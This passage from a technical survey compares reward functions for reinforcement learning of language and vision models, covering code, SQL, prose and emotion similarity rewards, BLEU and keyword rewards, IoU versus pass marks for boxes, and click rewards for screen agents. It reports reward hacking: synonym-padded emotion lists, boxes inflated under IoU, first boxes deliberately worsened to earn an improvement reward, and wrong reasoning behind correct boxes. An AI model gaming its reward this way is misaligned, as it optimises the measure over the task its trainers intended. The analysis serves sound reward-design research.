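They say this happens because the penalty can reward wrong code for using only one language. If every rollout in a group either contains wrong code or mixes languages, the penalty favours the wrong code. Without the penalty, all the rollouts earn 0 and the group has no effect on training.

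Checking answers by running code also takes time and setup. For one batch of 128 problems with eight rollouts each, checking took 1,172 seconds, or 416 seconds after Wang and colleagues let the checks run alongside other work. Repairing real software requires a separate environment for each project. They say this has limited earlier training sets to about 10,000 tasks, which is why they used similarity for that stage.

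#### Database queries

SQL database queries fall between these cases, because they take little compute to run and their parts are easy to compare. If the reference query is `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE age >= 18`, replacing the condition with `NOT age < 18` gives the same list of names, while `age <= 18` gives the wrong one. But a reward based on the Jaccard index over the words and symbols gives the correct rewrite 0.70, which is lower than the 0.78 it gives the wrong query.

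A designer could restrict the comparison to table and column names. All three queries use the table "staff" and the columns "name" and "age", so each would score 1. This gives credit to a model that has found the right table but can't yet write a working query. However, the score is the same whether the query's condition is right or wrong, so the reward also needs a larger term for returning the right rows.

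Running the query can miss errors too. If nobody in the test database is exactly 18, `age > 18` returns the same names as the reference and passes. Testing on several databases, with entries at the boundary, makes this less likely.

### Copying the words of a good explanation

Prose can't be checked with unit tests the way code can. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may share almost no words with the original. If the reference is "Aspirin is not safe for children", then "Aspirin is safe for children" gets a token F1 of 0.91, and "Kids should avoid aspirin" gets 0.20.

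The same difficulty arises when the reward compares a model's reasoning with a stored explanation. Kansal and Jha (2026) tried such a reward in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, using multiple-choice medical questions that require several facts in sequence. They built each question from a path through a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. For each question, they stored the path and an explanation written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

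One reward was the Jaccard index between the words in the model's reasoning and the words in the stored explanation, reduced if the model repeated itself. This measure gives "therefore" the same weight as the name of a disease. It also penalizes brevity. A correct argument that uses only words from the explanation, but half as many different ones, scores 0.50.

Their alternative reward counted only the entities on the path. If E is the set of words that name these entities and X is the set of words in the model's reasoning, the coverage is

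$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|X \cap E|}{|E|}$$

This measures recall, so extra words don't lower it. The path reward was 1.2 times the coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two of these words appeared, and it was lower for repetitive text. Neither reward measures whether the reasoning connects the facts correctly, so a paragraph that names every entity but draws the wrong conclusion can get full marks on both.

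Kansal and Jha trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each of these rewards added to a reward of 1 for the correct option. They also trained it with the correctness reward alone. Before training, the model answered 65.0% of the test questions correctly.

| Training questions | Correctness only | With Jaccard | With path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 65.7% | 64.2% |
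| 24,660 | 70.2% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

In these runs, adding either the Jaccard reward or the path reward lowered accuracy at every training-set size. Jaccard did better than the path reward with the two smaller training sets and worse with the largest. Kansal and Jha prefer the path reward and describe the Jaccard reward as encouraging imitation of style.

The group size helps explain why an added similarity reward could do harm. Each question had only two sampled rollouts. When their rewards differ, GRPO gives the rollout with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, no matter how small the difference is. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the correctness reward combined with Jaccard practically always determines which one gets the +1. But if both are right or both are wrong, the overlap with the explanation determines it, and the update is just as strong.

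At an accuracy of 65%, at least 54% of such pairs would have two right answers or two wrong ones, so word overlap alone would determine more than half of the updates. These pairs would contribute nothing if correctness were the only reward. This calculation assumes that the rollouts for a question are independent, and the share is higher if some questions are harder than others.

#### A better result after training on explanations

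The path reward looked much better when Kansal and Jha first trained the model on 19,660 questions with worked explanations, then used reinforcement learning on another 5,000. Correctness alone reached 79.5%, path coverage alone 79.3%, and their preferred combination 82.2%. In this setting, they tested Jaccard only as part of a mix of all their rewards. That mix scored 55.2%, but it also included a reward for features such as numbered steps and words like "therefore", so Jaccard may not be the cause of the low score.

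The winning combination's result is also odd. It gave 0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, instead of 1 and 0. A constant added to every reward has no effect in GRPO, so the only change that matters is that the gap between right and wrong grew from 1.0 to 1.1. Without the path reward, both versions scored 79.5%, as expected. With it, the version using 0.1 and −1 scored 82.2%, while the version using 1 and 0 scored 68.0%.

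A slightly larger gap shouldn't produce a difference of 14 points. Either training with the path reward was unstable, or something else differed between the runs. Either way, the differences of one to three points between Jaccard and path coverage are weak evidence about which is better.

### When the answer really is a set

Word overlap makes more sense when word order doesn't matter and each word stands for a separate part of the answer. For example, a person in a video can be both surprised and nervous, and a model that names only one of these emotions is half right. Lian and colleagues trained AffectGPT-R1 to name the emotions of people in videos.

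The main reward is F1 over sets of emotions. Before comparing the sets, a program reduces each word to a base form, merges synonyms, and groups related emotions using five published "emotion wheels", charts that arrange specific emotions under broader ones. It calculates F1 for each wheel and averages the results. "Joyful" can therefore match "happy", even though ordinary word overlap would count the difference as an error.

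They used the Jaccard index to keep the model's reasoning consistent with its own final answer. A second language model extracted the emotions mentioned in the reasoning, and this reward was the Jaccard overlap between those emotions and the ones in the answer. The table shows some of their results on 532 test videos, scored by the same kind of F1 as the main reward.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
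| No reinforcement learning | 62.52 |
| F1 of the answer | 63.35 |
| F1 of the emotions in the reasoning | 64.98 |
| Jaccard between reasoning and answer | 57.55 |
| F1 of the answer, plus format | 66.49 |
| F1 of the answer, plus format and Jaccard | 65.38 |

Used alone, the Jaccard reward lowered the score by 5 points. This reward compares the model's reasoning with its answer and doesn't use the reference, so a model that reasons its way to "angry" and then answers "angry" gets the full reward even if the person is happy. The result shows that consistency is a poor substitute for correctness, but it is little evidence of how well Jaccard would work for comparing an answer with a reference.

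#### Listing synonyms

Under the F1 reward, the model began to give long lists of emotion words, many of them nearly the same. Suppose the reference is "happy, surprised". The answers "happy" and "happy, joyful, cheerful" both score 0.67, because the program merges synonyms before it counts them. Adding synonyms therefore doesn't lower the score, and it might raise the score if the program assigns one of them to a different group that matches another part of the reference.

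Plain F1 also rewards hedging, but each wrong addition lowers precision. Here, the attempt to treat synonyms fairly removed that penalty for some additions. A similarity measure that accepts more correct answers may also create new ways to raise the reward without improving the answer.

Lian and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty if the model listed more emotions than the reference did. If the answer has a words and the reference has b, with a greater than b, the three versions they tried are

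$$P_1 = \frac{1}{a-b+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{b}{a}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{\log b}{\log a}$$

For three reference emotions and six listed ones, the factors are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61. All three penalties stopped the long lists. The score was 68.39 without a penalty, 68.05 with P₃, 67.79 with P₂ and 67.44 with P₁. These models answered without reasoning first, which had improved the results. The penalties lowered the score by less than one point, so the long lists had added very little to it.

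Lian and colleagues recommend P₂ or P₃ because P₁, the strictest, also reduced the reward during training. But P₃ has a flaw that might not show in the average score. If the reference contains one emotion, log b is 0, so any answer with two or more words gets no reward, even if it includes the right one. P₂ gives a two-word answer half the reward in that case, so it seems safer.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, describes the same long lists and penalties. In both papers, the test score merges synonyms the same way the reward does, so it can't detect the problem. The researchers had to look at the answers, or at least count the words, to find it.

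### Long answers and several references

Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or an explanation, may have no short list of right answers. One option is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. Matching phrases makes it more sensitive to word order than token F1, but it can still give a good paraphrase a low score.

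Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compared BLEU with other rewards on 10,000 open-ended requests that GPT-4o-mini had answered. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO. The table gives the average score on five tests of instruction following and open-ended answering.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
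| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| BLEU reward | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Imitating the 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Keyword and style reward | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The models clearly learned something from the BLEU reward, since random rewards hardly helped. But they scored lower than models trained to imitate the same 10,000 references, by 2.9 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. If a reward mainly measures whether the model has copied the reference, imitation can be a more direct way to learn from it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that gives high scores to good answers even when they differ from the reference.

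The keyword and style reward, which Jiang and colleagues call RLVRR, tries to do this by ignoring most of the reference's wording. Before training, a language model lists the key points an answer should cover and picks keywords for each from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference text. During training, a program finds these keywords in the model's answer and compares their order with that in the reference.

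For each key point, let K be the sequence of keywords in the reference and L the sequence in the model's answer. The score is

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest sequence that appears in order in both } K \text{ and } L}{\max(|K|, |L|)}$$

The content reward is the average over all key points. Suppose the reference mentions "fever", "rest" and "doctor" in that order. An answer that mentions them in the order "rest", "fever", "doctor" scores 0.67. An answer that mentions "fever" three times before "rest" and "doctor" scores 3/5, or 0.60, so repeating a keyword lowers the score. Other words have no effect on this part of the reward.

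The second half of the reward checks style. A language model writes small programs that test for measurable features of the reference, such as its length or use of headings, and the reward is a weighted sum of the results. If the checks include length, they keep the model being trained from padding its answer with unrelated text. All the language-model work for the reward happens before training, so the reward takes only 0.71% more computing time than random rewards.

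Jiang and colleagues also used three reference answers per request and took the best score for each key point, which consistently improved the results. With three references, a correct point is more likely to match one of the phrasings, and an answer can match different references on different points. But three references cover only a few of the possible phrasings, and a correct answer still earns nothing for a point that none of them makes.

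The keyword reward beat the learned reward model by 2.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 2.5 at 7 billion. Some of this lead may arise because GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the answers, favors answers like those of GPT-4o-mini, a related model that wrote the references and chose the keywords. But this can't explain all of it, because the keyword reward also led on IFEval, where fixed rules check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the keyword reward scored 47.8% on IFEval, compared with 43.2% for the learned reward model and 39.5% for BLEU.

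Keywords are still a limited test of meaning. "Aspirin is safe for children" and "Aspirin is not safe for children" contain the same keywords, unless "not safe" is one of them. This reward suits requests where the main risk is leaving out a point, but is less suitable where the answer might get a point wrong.

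## Is IoU a better reward than a pass mark for drawing one box?

A box is easier to grade than an explanation because its overlap with the reference measures its quality well. Exact match is still useless, because for a 100-by-100-pixel reference box, 681 boxes with whole-pixel corners have an IoU of at least 0.95, and exact match would reject all but one of them.

Raw IoU rewards every improvement in overlap, while a pass mark rewards a box only for reaching a threshold, usually 0.5. Raw IoU is therefore the better reward in principle when precise boxes matter, but the experimental support for it is mostly indirect.

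### One training step

In referring expression comprehension, the model gets an image and a phrase, such as "the cup on the left", and has to draw a box around the object. RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg are the standard question sets. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on all three with GRPO. One training step works as follows:

1. The model receives the image and a request for the coordinates of the region that the phrase describes.
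2. It produces eight rollouts, each with some reasoning followed by four numbers for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box.
3. A program calculates the IoU of each box with the reference and adds 1 if the output has the right format.
4. GRPO turns the eight totals into advantages and updates the model.

Suppose the reference box has its corners at (100, 100) and (200, 200), and there are only four rollouts, all in the right format.

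| Predicted box | IoU | Advantage | Pass mark at 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105, 100, 205, 200 | 0.90 | +1.25 | 1 | +1 |
| 120, 100, 220, 200 | 0.67 | +0.56 | 1 | +1 |
| 150, 100, 250, 200 | 0.33 | −0.42 | 0 | −1 |
| 300, 100, 400, 200 (another cup) | 0 | −1.39 | 0 | −1 |

The pass mark gives the same reward for an error of 5 pixels as for one of 20, and the same reward for a badly placed box on the right cup as for a box on the wrong cup. IoU scores all four cases differently. But neither reward identifies which coordinate was wrong, so if three edges are perfect and the fourth is far off, GRPO raises or lowers the probability of all four numbers together.

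The table shows the accuracy Shen and colleagues reported after 600 steps. The model didn't train on LISA-Grounding, a harder test whose questions require some reasoning about the scene.

| Test | Before training | Supervised training | IoU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 88.7% | 88.7% | 90.6% |
| RefCOCO+ | 82.0% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| RefCOCOg | 86.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| LISA-Grounding | 56.5% | 54.8% | 63.1% |

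Raw IoU works as a reward, and its gain over supervised training carries over to the harder test. But that comparison doesn't show that a pass mark would have done worse, because it only sets IoU against supervised training.

Raw IoU plus a format term became a common reward in 2025. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, attribute it to three early methods, VLM-R1, Visual-RFT and UniVG-R1. Some later models use more elaborate rewards. *GroundAnything* (2026), for example, weights finding the complete set of boxes at 0.7 and strict localisation at 0.3.

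### How often does a pass mark give no signal?

Sun and colleagues published figures that allow a rough answer. Each of their questions describes a task, such as holding soapy water while rinsing dishes, and the model has to find a suitable object. They sampled eight boxes for each of 15,627 training questions and sorted the questions by how many boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Difficulty | Questions | Boxes that passed, out of 8 | Average IoU | Boxes with an IoU of 0 |
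|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,757 | 7.6 | 0.85 | 2% |
| Medium | 1,988 | 4.1 | 0.48 | 24% |
| Hard | 1,536 | 1.4 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Very hard | 2,346 | 0 | 0.05 | 68% |

With a pass mark of 0.5, all of the very hard questions and most of the easy ones would contribute nothing to the update. The easy questions average 7.58 passes out of 8, which requires all eight boxes to pass on at least 58% of them. The very hard questions and the easy questions with eight passes together make up at least 51% of the training set. In practice, raw IoU gives no signal only when all eight boxes miss the object completely.

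More signal isn't necessarily better, though. On very hard questions, the IoUs within a group typically differ by only a few hundredths, and GRPO scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. When Sun and colleagues trained only on questions that the model had previously failed, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 60.8% over 500 steps. Their reward had other terms besides IoU, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that the model learns little from ranking very poor boxes by their slight overlap. They got their best results by leaving out questions with no passing box and training mostly on medium and easy ones.

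The case for raw IoU therefore depends more on the easy questions, where the model has already found the object and only raw IoU still rewards it for drawing a tighter box.

### Each reward favours its own measure

Researchers usually report the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5, and sometimes above 0.7 or 0.9 as well. The average pass-mark reward is the accuracy at its threshold. Raw IoU is the average over all possible thresholds, because

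$$\text{IoU} = \int_0^1 [\text{IoU} > \delta]\; d\delta$$

where the bracket is 1 if the box passes the threshold δ and 0 otherwise. A model that trains on a pass mark of 0.5 therefore has an advantage when the test also uses 0.5.

Suppose one model always draws a loose box with an IoU of 0.60. Another draws a nearly perfect box, with an IoU of 0.95, on 70% of the questions and misses completely on the rest.

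| Measure | Always loose | Precise or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy at 0.7 | 0% | 70% |
| Accuracy at 0.9 | 0% | 70% |
| Average IoU | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The loose model scores much higher under the pass mark, while the precise one scores slightly higher under IoU. Which model is better depends on the use. A robot that only needs to look in the right direction can work with loose boxes, but measuring a tumour requires precise ones.

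The two measures can also rank real models differently. A 3-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained with their own method reached 65.2% accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and an average IoU of 0.558. Their version of UniVG-R1 had a lower accuracy, 62.7%, but a higher average IoU, 0.576. Both rewards included raw IoU, so the reward doesn't explain the reversal, but reporting only one measure would have hidden it.

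The strict thresholds also leave the most room for improvement. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, Tripathy and Krishnan (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model before any further training. Of its boxes, 79.6% passed at a threshold of 0.5, 70.9% at 0.7 and 45.5% at 0.9. About a third were therefore good enough to pass at 0.5 but not at 0.9.

### What the experiments compared

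A direct test would train the same model on RefCOCO with raw IoU and with a pass mark of 0.5, repeat each run several times, and report all three accuracies. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) comes close. Averaged over the three RefCOCO sets, a model scored 87.8% when trained with an IoU reward and 88.3% with a "dynamic" IoU reward. The paper describes the IoU reward as VLM-R1's fixed-threshold reward, but Shen and colleagues define VLM-R1's reward as raw IoU, so it is unclear whether dynamic IoU beat a pass mark or raw IoU.

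The half-point difference may also be chance. In *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated ordinary GRPO training four times on a 3-billion-parameter model. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 to 0.6 points on the RefCOCO tests and 1.1 points on LISA-Grounding.

Comparisons between different pass marks give clearer evidence that the threshold matters. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) describes runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on images with several objects. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model learned quickly but later got worse, and its predictions drifted among several coarse boxes that all passed. With a pass mark of 0.99, its boxes were more precise, but it learned much more slowly. (Raising the threshold during training avoided both problems.)

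The drift makes sense under GRPO, because once every box in a group passes, nothing keeps the boxes from getting looser as the model trains on other questions. Raw IoU would still give tighter boxes a higher reward.

A low pass mark can do even more damage. *OPERA* (2026) reports that a system for outlining objects in video scored 53.3 with a pass mark of 0.5 and 26.7 with a pass mark of 0.3, measured by the average of mask overlap and outline accuracy. The training reward ended up similar in both cases (0.80 and about 0.75), because the lower pass mark let oversized boxes through. If a box contains the whole object, its IoU is the object's area divided by the box's area, so a box can be up to 3.3 times the object's area and still pass at 0.3. The limit is 2 times at 0.5 and 1.1 times at 0.9.

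*SAM-R1* (2025) reports a smaller effect for image segmentation, where the reward depends on the overlap between masks. Average overlap on a test that requires reasoning was 56.5% with a threshold of 0.5 and 58.6% with the best of three fixed thresholds.

Some evidence also favors binary rewards. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) gave a model an extra reward for descriptions that set the target apart from its surroundings. A yes-or-no version of this reward worked better than two continuous versions, and the paper attributes the difference to noise and changes of scale in the continuous scores. This explanation may well be right for scores that measure how well a description fits an image, but it applies less to IoU, which always runs from 0 to 1 and is as exact as the reference box.

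On balance, these results are better evidence that a badly chosen threshold can hurt training than that raw IoU is the superior reward. But raw IoU needs no threshold, which is a good reason to start with it.

### When the boxes don't touch

Generalised IoU gives different scores to boxes that miss the object, which all have an IoU of 0. It takes the smallest box C that encloses both the prediction and the reference, and subtracts from the IoU the share of C that neither of them covers:

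$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{\text{area of } C - \text{area of union}}{\text{area of } C}$$

If the centres of two 100 by 100 pixel boxes are 150 pixels apart horizontally, the enclosing box is 250 by 100 pixels. The boxes cover 20,000 of its 25,000 pixels, so the score is −0.2. At 300 pixels apart, they cover half of the enclosing box and the score is −0.5. Negative scores cause no problems in GRPO.

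Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GRASP*, took a different approach. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find objects in satellite and aerial images, with a pass mark of 0.5 and an added reward for the distance between the centres of the boxes. If the centres are Δx and Δy apart, and the reference box has width w and height h, the added reward is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{0.5}\right), \qquad d = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|\Delta x|}{w} + \frac{|\Delta y|}{h}\right)$$

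The table compares the scores for a predicted box of the right size that is too far to one side.

| Shift in pixels | IoU | Generalised IoU | GRASP's distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

The distance reward restores the ranking of boxes that fail the pass mark, but for boxes of equal size it reaches 0 as soon as they stop touching. If the error is diagonal, it reaches 0 while they still overlap. A box that is 50 pixels off both sideways and downwards has an IoU of 0.14 but gets no distance reward. GRASP's addition therefore fixes a weakness of the pass mark, but not raw IoU's inability to rank boxes that don't overlap.

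Generalised IoU does rank complete misses, though not always sensibly. Suppose the prediction is 150 pixels to the right of the reference, leaving a 50-pixel gap between them. If the model extends its box another 100 pixels to the right, away from the object, the score rises from −0.20 to −0.14, because the gap is now a smaller part of the enclosing box.

A more basic objection is that a model may miss because it chose the wrong object, not because it aimed badly. Distance is useful feedback for poor aim, but if the model drew a good box around the wrong cup, the distance between the cups has little to do with how badly it misread the phrase.

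*MedGround-R1* (2025) addresses this second kind of miss in medical images by adding a reward that distinguishes misses related in meaning to the target from unrelated ones. Removing this reward lowered performance moderately, while removing the overlap reward caused a collapse.

Other medical models combine overlap with distance. *MedMO* (2026) uses generalised IoU and the distance between box coordinates. *MedReasoner* (2025) uses ordinary IoU with separate terms for the corners and for the size and shape of the box.

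#### Time intervals in video

The same formula, with time in place of area, can score a model that has to find when something happens in a video. If the event runs from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 12 to 22, the overlap is 8 seconds, the union is 12 seconds, and the IoU is 0.67.

Complete misses are a serious problem in video because events are often short. Suppose a model has to find a 5-second event in the middle of a 2-minute video, and it guesses 5-second intervals at random. About 9% of its guesses overlap the event, and about 3% have an IoU above the 0.5 pass mark. In a group of eight guesses, at least one would earn a reward 52% of the time with raw IoU, compared with 21% with the pass mark. Raw IoU is more informative, but almost half the groups still give no signal. Generalised IoU would rank the misses, and in one dimension it is always correct to reward a miss for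 being closer.

### A correct box with the wrong reasoning

IoU depends only on the four coordinates. If the reasoning in one rollout concludes "bucket" and in another "tray", but both draw the same box, they get the same reward. GRPO then reinforces the reasoning in both.

Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on worked examples of reasoning, then applied 500 steps of reinforcement learning with IoU and format rewards. They tested the model on 10,000 questions before and after the reinforcement learning, and counted a response as drifted if its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 but the object's label was wrong.

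Accuracy at 0.5 rose from 61.4% to 62.7%, and drifted responses rose from 4.0% to 5.0% of all questions. Of the 539 boxes that went from wrong to right, 85 (15.8%) had the wrong label, compared with 6.5% of the correct boxes before reinforcement learning. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because questions the model has only just learned to answer are likely to be harder than average. Among all correct boxes, the share with the wrong label rose from 6.5% before training to 7.9% after, a smaller increase that is still unlikely to be due to chance.

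The label is also only a stand-in for the reasoning, which Sun and colleagues didn't grade directly. A pass mark doesn't grade the reasoning either, so this isn't an argument for using one.

Their remedy, called Rita, adds a reward for reasoning that supports the right answer. The program keeps the model's reasoning, replaces its answer with the reference answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to that answer. A second added term multiplies this probability by the predicted box's IoU minus 0.1, so the term is negative if the box largely misses the object. With both additions, the share of responses with a correct box and a correct label rose from 61.4% to 63.7% on typical requests and from 54.4% to 56.5% on unusual ones. Rita requires an extra pass through the model for every rollout.

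*Think Before You Locate* (2026) suggests that a mixed result in medical imaging may also arise because IoU rewards overlap whether or not the model has recognised the right finding, though the paper didn't test this explanation. Reinforcement learning with IoU and format rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average IoU by only 0.4 points overall. The model gained 3.1 points on tracking objects but lost 4.6 points on locating a named lesion or body structure.

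That explanation seems incomplete, because a model that confuses one finding with another usually draws its box in the wrong place, which lowers the IoU. Here the model got worse at what the reward measured, so training on the other tasks may have interfered with this one.

### Why the model stays uncertain

Li and colleagues found another difference between drawing boxes and answering questions with a single right answer. They compared entropy in two models of 3 billion parameters, one trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and the other on grounding. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words or numbers. During training, it fell to very low values in the reasoning model but stayed high in the grounding model, especially for coordinates and object names.

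They attribute this to many boxes earning almost the same reward. If the only correct answer to a problem is 20, training concentrates the probability on 20, but if 681 boxes have an IoU of at least 0.95, training does little to favor any one of them. Errors in the hand-drawn references further obscure the differences between the boxes.

A pass mark therefore wouldn't make the model more decisive, even though it is a yes-or-no reward. Decisiveness depends on how many answers earn nearly the highest reward, not on whether the reward is graded, and a pass mark of 0.5 gives the full reward to far more than 681 boxes.

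High entropy isn't clearly a fault, either, since some variation in the coordinates is harmless if all the likely boxes are good. Li and colleagues adjusted GRPO to raise or lower entropy, and the best setting lowered it for the 2- and 3-billion-parameter models but raised it for the 8-billion-parameter model. The average gains over ordinary GRPO were 1.1, 0.3 and 0.9 points.

### Adding terms to IoU

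Raw IoU on a single final box is hard to exploit, since a model can't raise its overlap with the reference without drawing a better box, but this protection is easily lost when the reward uses IoU differently. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that draws a first box and then corrects it. In one test, part of the reward was the improvement in IoU from the first box to the last. After some training, the IoU of the first box fell towards 0, because a worse first box left more room for improvement.

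Reward shaping avoids this kind of exploit only if every attempt starts from the same point, but here the model chose its own starting point. The full version of the reward also increases with the quality of the first box, and it measures improvement against a baseline calculated before training, which the model can't influence.

Tripathy and Krishnan also trained a model to draw a box and correct it twice. They first tried a reward with six parts, covering improvement, convergence, efficiency, format, and penalties for getting worse or standing still. It had 15 adjustable settings, and training was unstable because the parts varied a lot and partly cancelled one another out. They replaced it with the IoU of the final box plus a small format term:

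$$R = \text{IoU}_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \times (\text{share of the three boxes in a valid format})$$

Training then became stable. This is an observation from early experiments, and the paper gives no figures for the six-part reward to compare against. The simple reward didn't make correction worthwhile either. After training, the first box was right 79.4% of the time, but the final box was right only 73.9% of the time.

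Even the balance between the location and format rewards may matter. *OPERA* reached its best score, 53.3, with a weight of 0.8 on the location reward. It scored 50.3 with no format reward, but only 37.4 and 25.0 when the location weight was lowered to 0.6 and 0.4. These drops are surprisingly large. Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the reward's scale, so the weights cancel out once every rollout in a group has the right format. Either the model kept making formatting errors, or something besides the weights differed between the runs.

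## Which reward trains models to click the right place on a screen?

A model that operates a computer through its screen receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as "open the print menu", and answers with a point to click or a box whose centre becomes the click. Any point inside a button works equally well, so the standard tests count a click as correct if it falls inside the reference box. Among these tests, ScreenSpot covers phone, desktop and web screens, ScreenSpot-v2 corrects some of its labels, and ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software.

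For clicks, unlike objects in photographs, the yes-or-no test is very nearly the goal itself, and box overlap is a substitute for it.

When the click lands at the centre of the predicted box, an IoU above 0.5 guarantees that it hits the button. If the centre lies outside the button, at least half of the box does too, so the IoU can't exceed 0.5. But a reward that requires an IoU above 0.5 also rejects many successful clicks. For example, a 10 by 10 pixel box in the middle of a 100 by 40 pixel button gives a perfect click but has an IoU of 0.025.

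Raw IoU can even be higher for a miss than for a hit. Suppose a box matches that button vertically but starts 10 pixels to its left and ends 120 pixels beyond its right edge. Its IoU is 0.43, but its centre is 5 pixels outside the button. A box of the same height that covers only the middle 30 pixels of the button's width has a lower IoU, 0.30, even though its centre is inside the button.

### Boxes that shrink and boxes that grow

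In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards for training a 3-billion-parameter model to predict boxes. The hit reward was 1 if the centre of the predicted box fell inside the reference box and 0 otherwise, and the other reward was raw IoU. Under the hit reward, accuracy rose, but IoU dropped later in training as the boxes became smaller than the buttons. Under the IoU reward, IoU rose but accuracy fell, and the boxes grew much larger than the buttons.

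Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the rollouts that GRPO favours under each reward, and the geometry supports their explanation. The hit reward depends on whether the box's centre falls inside the button, so the size of the box affects it only indirectly. A box that lies entirely within the button always scores a hit, but one that extends beyond the button may miss. If larger boxes miss more often, smaller ones get higher advantages.

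IoU penalizes a box that is too small more than one too large by the same number of pixels. If every edge of the box is 10 pixels inside the edge of a 100 by 40 pixel button, the IoU is 0.40. If every edge is 10 pixels outside, it is 0.56. A model unsure of the exact edges is therefore better off drawing the box too large.

Zhou and colleagues call both effects reward hacking. That seems right for the IoU reward, because the clicks got worse. The hit reward makes the boxes shrink, but that does no harm if the box is only used to choose where to click.

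To restrain both effects, they added a third term. If e₁ to e₄ are the errors of the four edges, as shares of the image's width or height, the term is

$$R_{\text{box}} = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{1-e_1}+\frac{1}{1-e_2}+\frac{1}{1-e_3}+\frac{1}{1-e_4}}$$

They describe it as a constraint on box size, but it measures how close each edge is to its correct position. It is also very lenient. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screen, a box still scores 0.95 when its vertical edges are 96 pixels off and its horizontal edges are 54 pixels off.

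Adding this term to the hit and IoU rewards improved both accuracy and IoU and brought the boxes closer to the right size. When the new term was the only reward, the model failed to produce correctly formatted answers. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened because even poor boxes received some reward. That explanation is puzzling, because if malformed answers received 0, rewarding any readable box should have taught the model the format.

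Their final reward was

$$R = \text{hit} + 0.25\,\text{IoU} + 0.125\,R_{\text{box}}$$

A miss earns at most 0.25 under this rule and a hit at least 1, so the graded terms can't rank a miss above a hit. The finished model scored 90.3% on ScreenSpot and 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Zhou and colleagues also stopped the model from reasoning before it answered and gave more weight to small targets, so these scores don't show how much the reward contributed.

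### Four rewards under the same training

Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *GuirlVG*. They trained a Qwen2.5-VL model separately with each of four rewards, using GRPO for 500 steps with six rollouts per instruction, and tested the resulting models on ScreenSpot.

| Model's answer | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 79.9% |
| Box | Raw IoU | 81.6% |
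| Point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the button's centre | 82.7% |
| Point | 1 if inside the button | 83.4% |

The untrained model scored 72.6%, so every reward helped. Among the rewards for boxes, raw IoU beat the pass mark by 1.7 points, even though the test didn't measure how tightly the box fitted. This makes sense because the pass mark gives many boxes that produce good clicks the same 0 it gives every miss.

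The simplest reward, which was the same as the test, did best. Kang and colleagues conclude that a reward should match what the model has to do. Their result supports this, but the two best runs also predicted points instead of boxes, and the comparison doesn't include boxes trained with a hit reward, so some of the advantage may come from producing two numbers instead of four.

The 80-pixel rule came close, although its radius was chosen because it gave the best results. It works poorly for both small and large targets. A click 70 pixels from the centre of a 20-pixel icon misses the icon but earns a reward of 1, while a correct click 150 pixels from the centre of a wide banner earns 0.

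Other settings affected accuracy at least as much as the choice of reward, which made a difference of 3.5 points between the best and worst options. With the point-in-button reward, Kang and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.4% to 87.4% by adjusting the penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Increasing the group size from six to eight rollouts then lowered accuracy to 83.9%.

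### Partial credit for coming close

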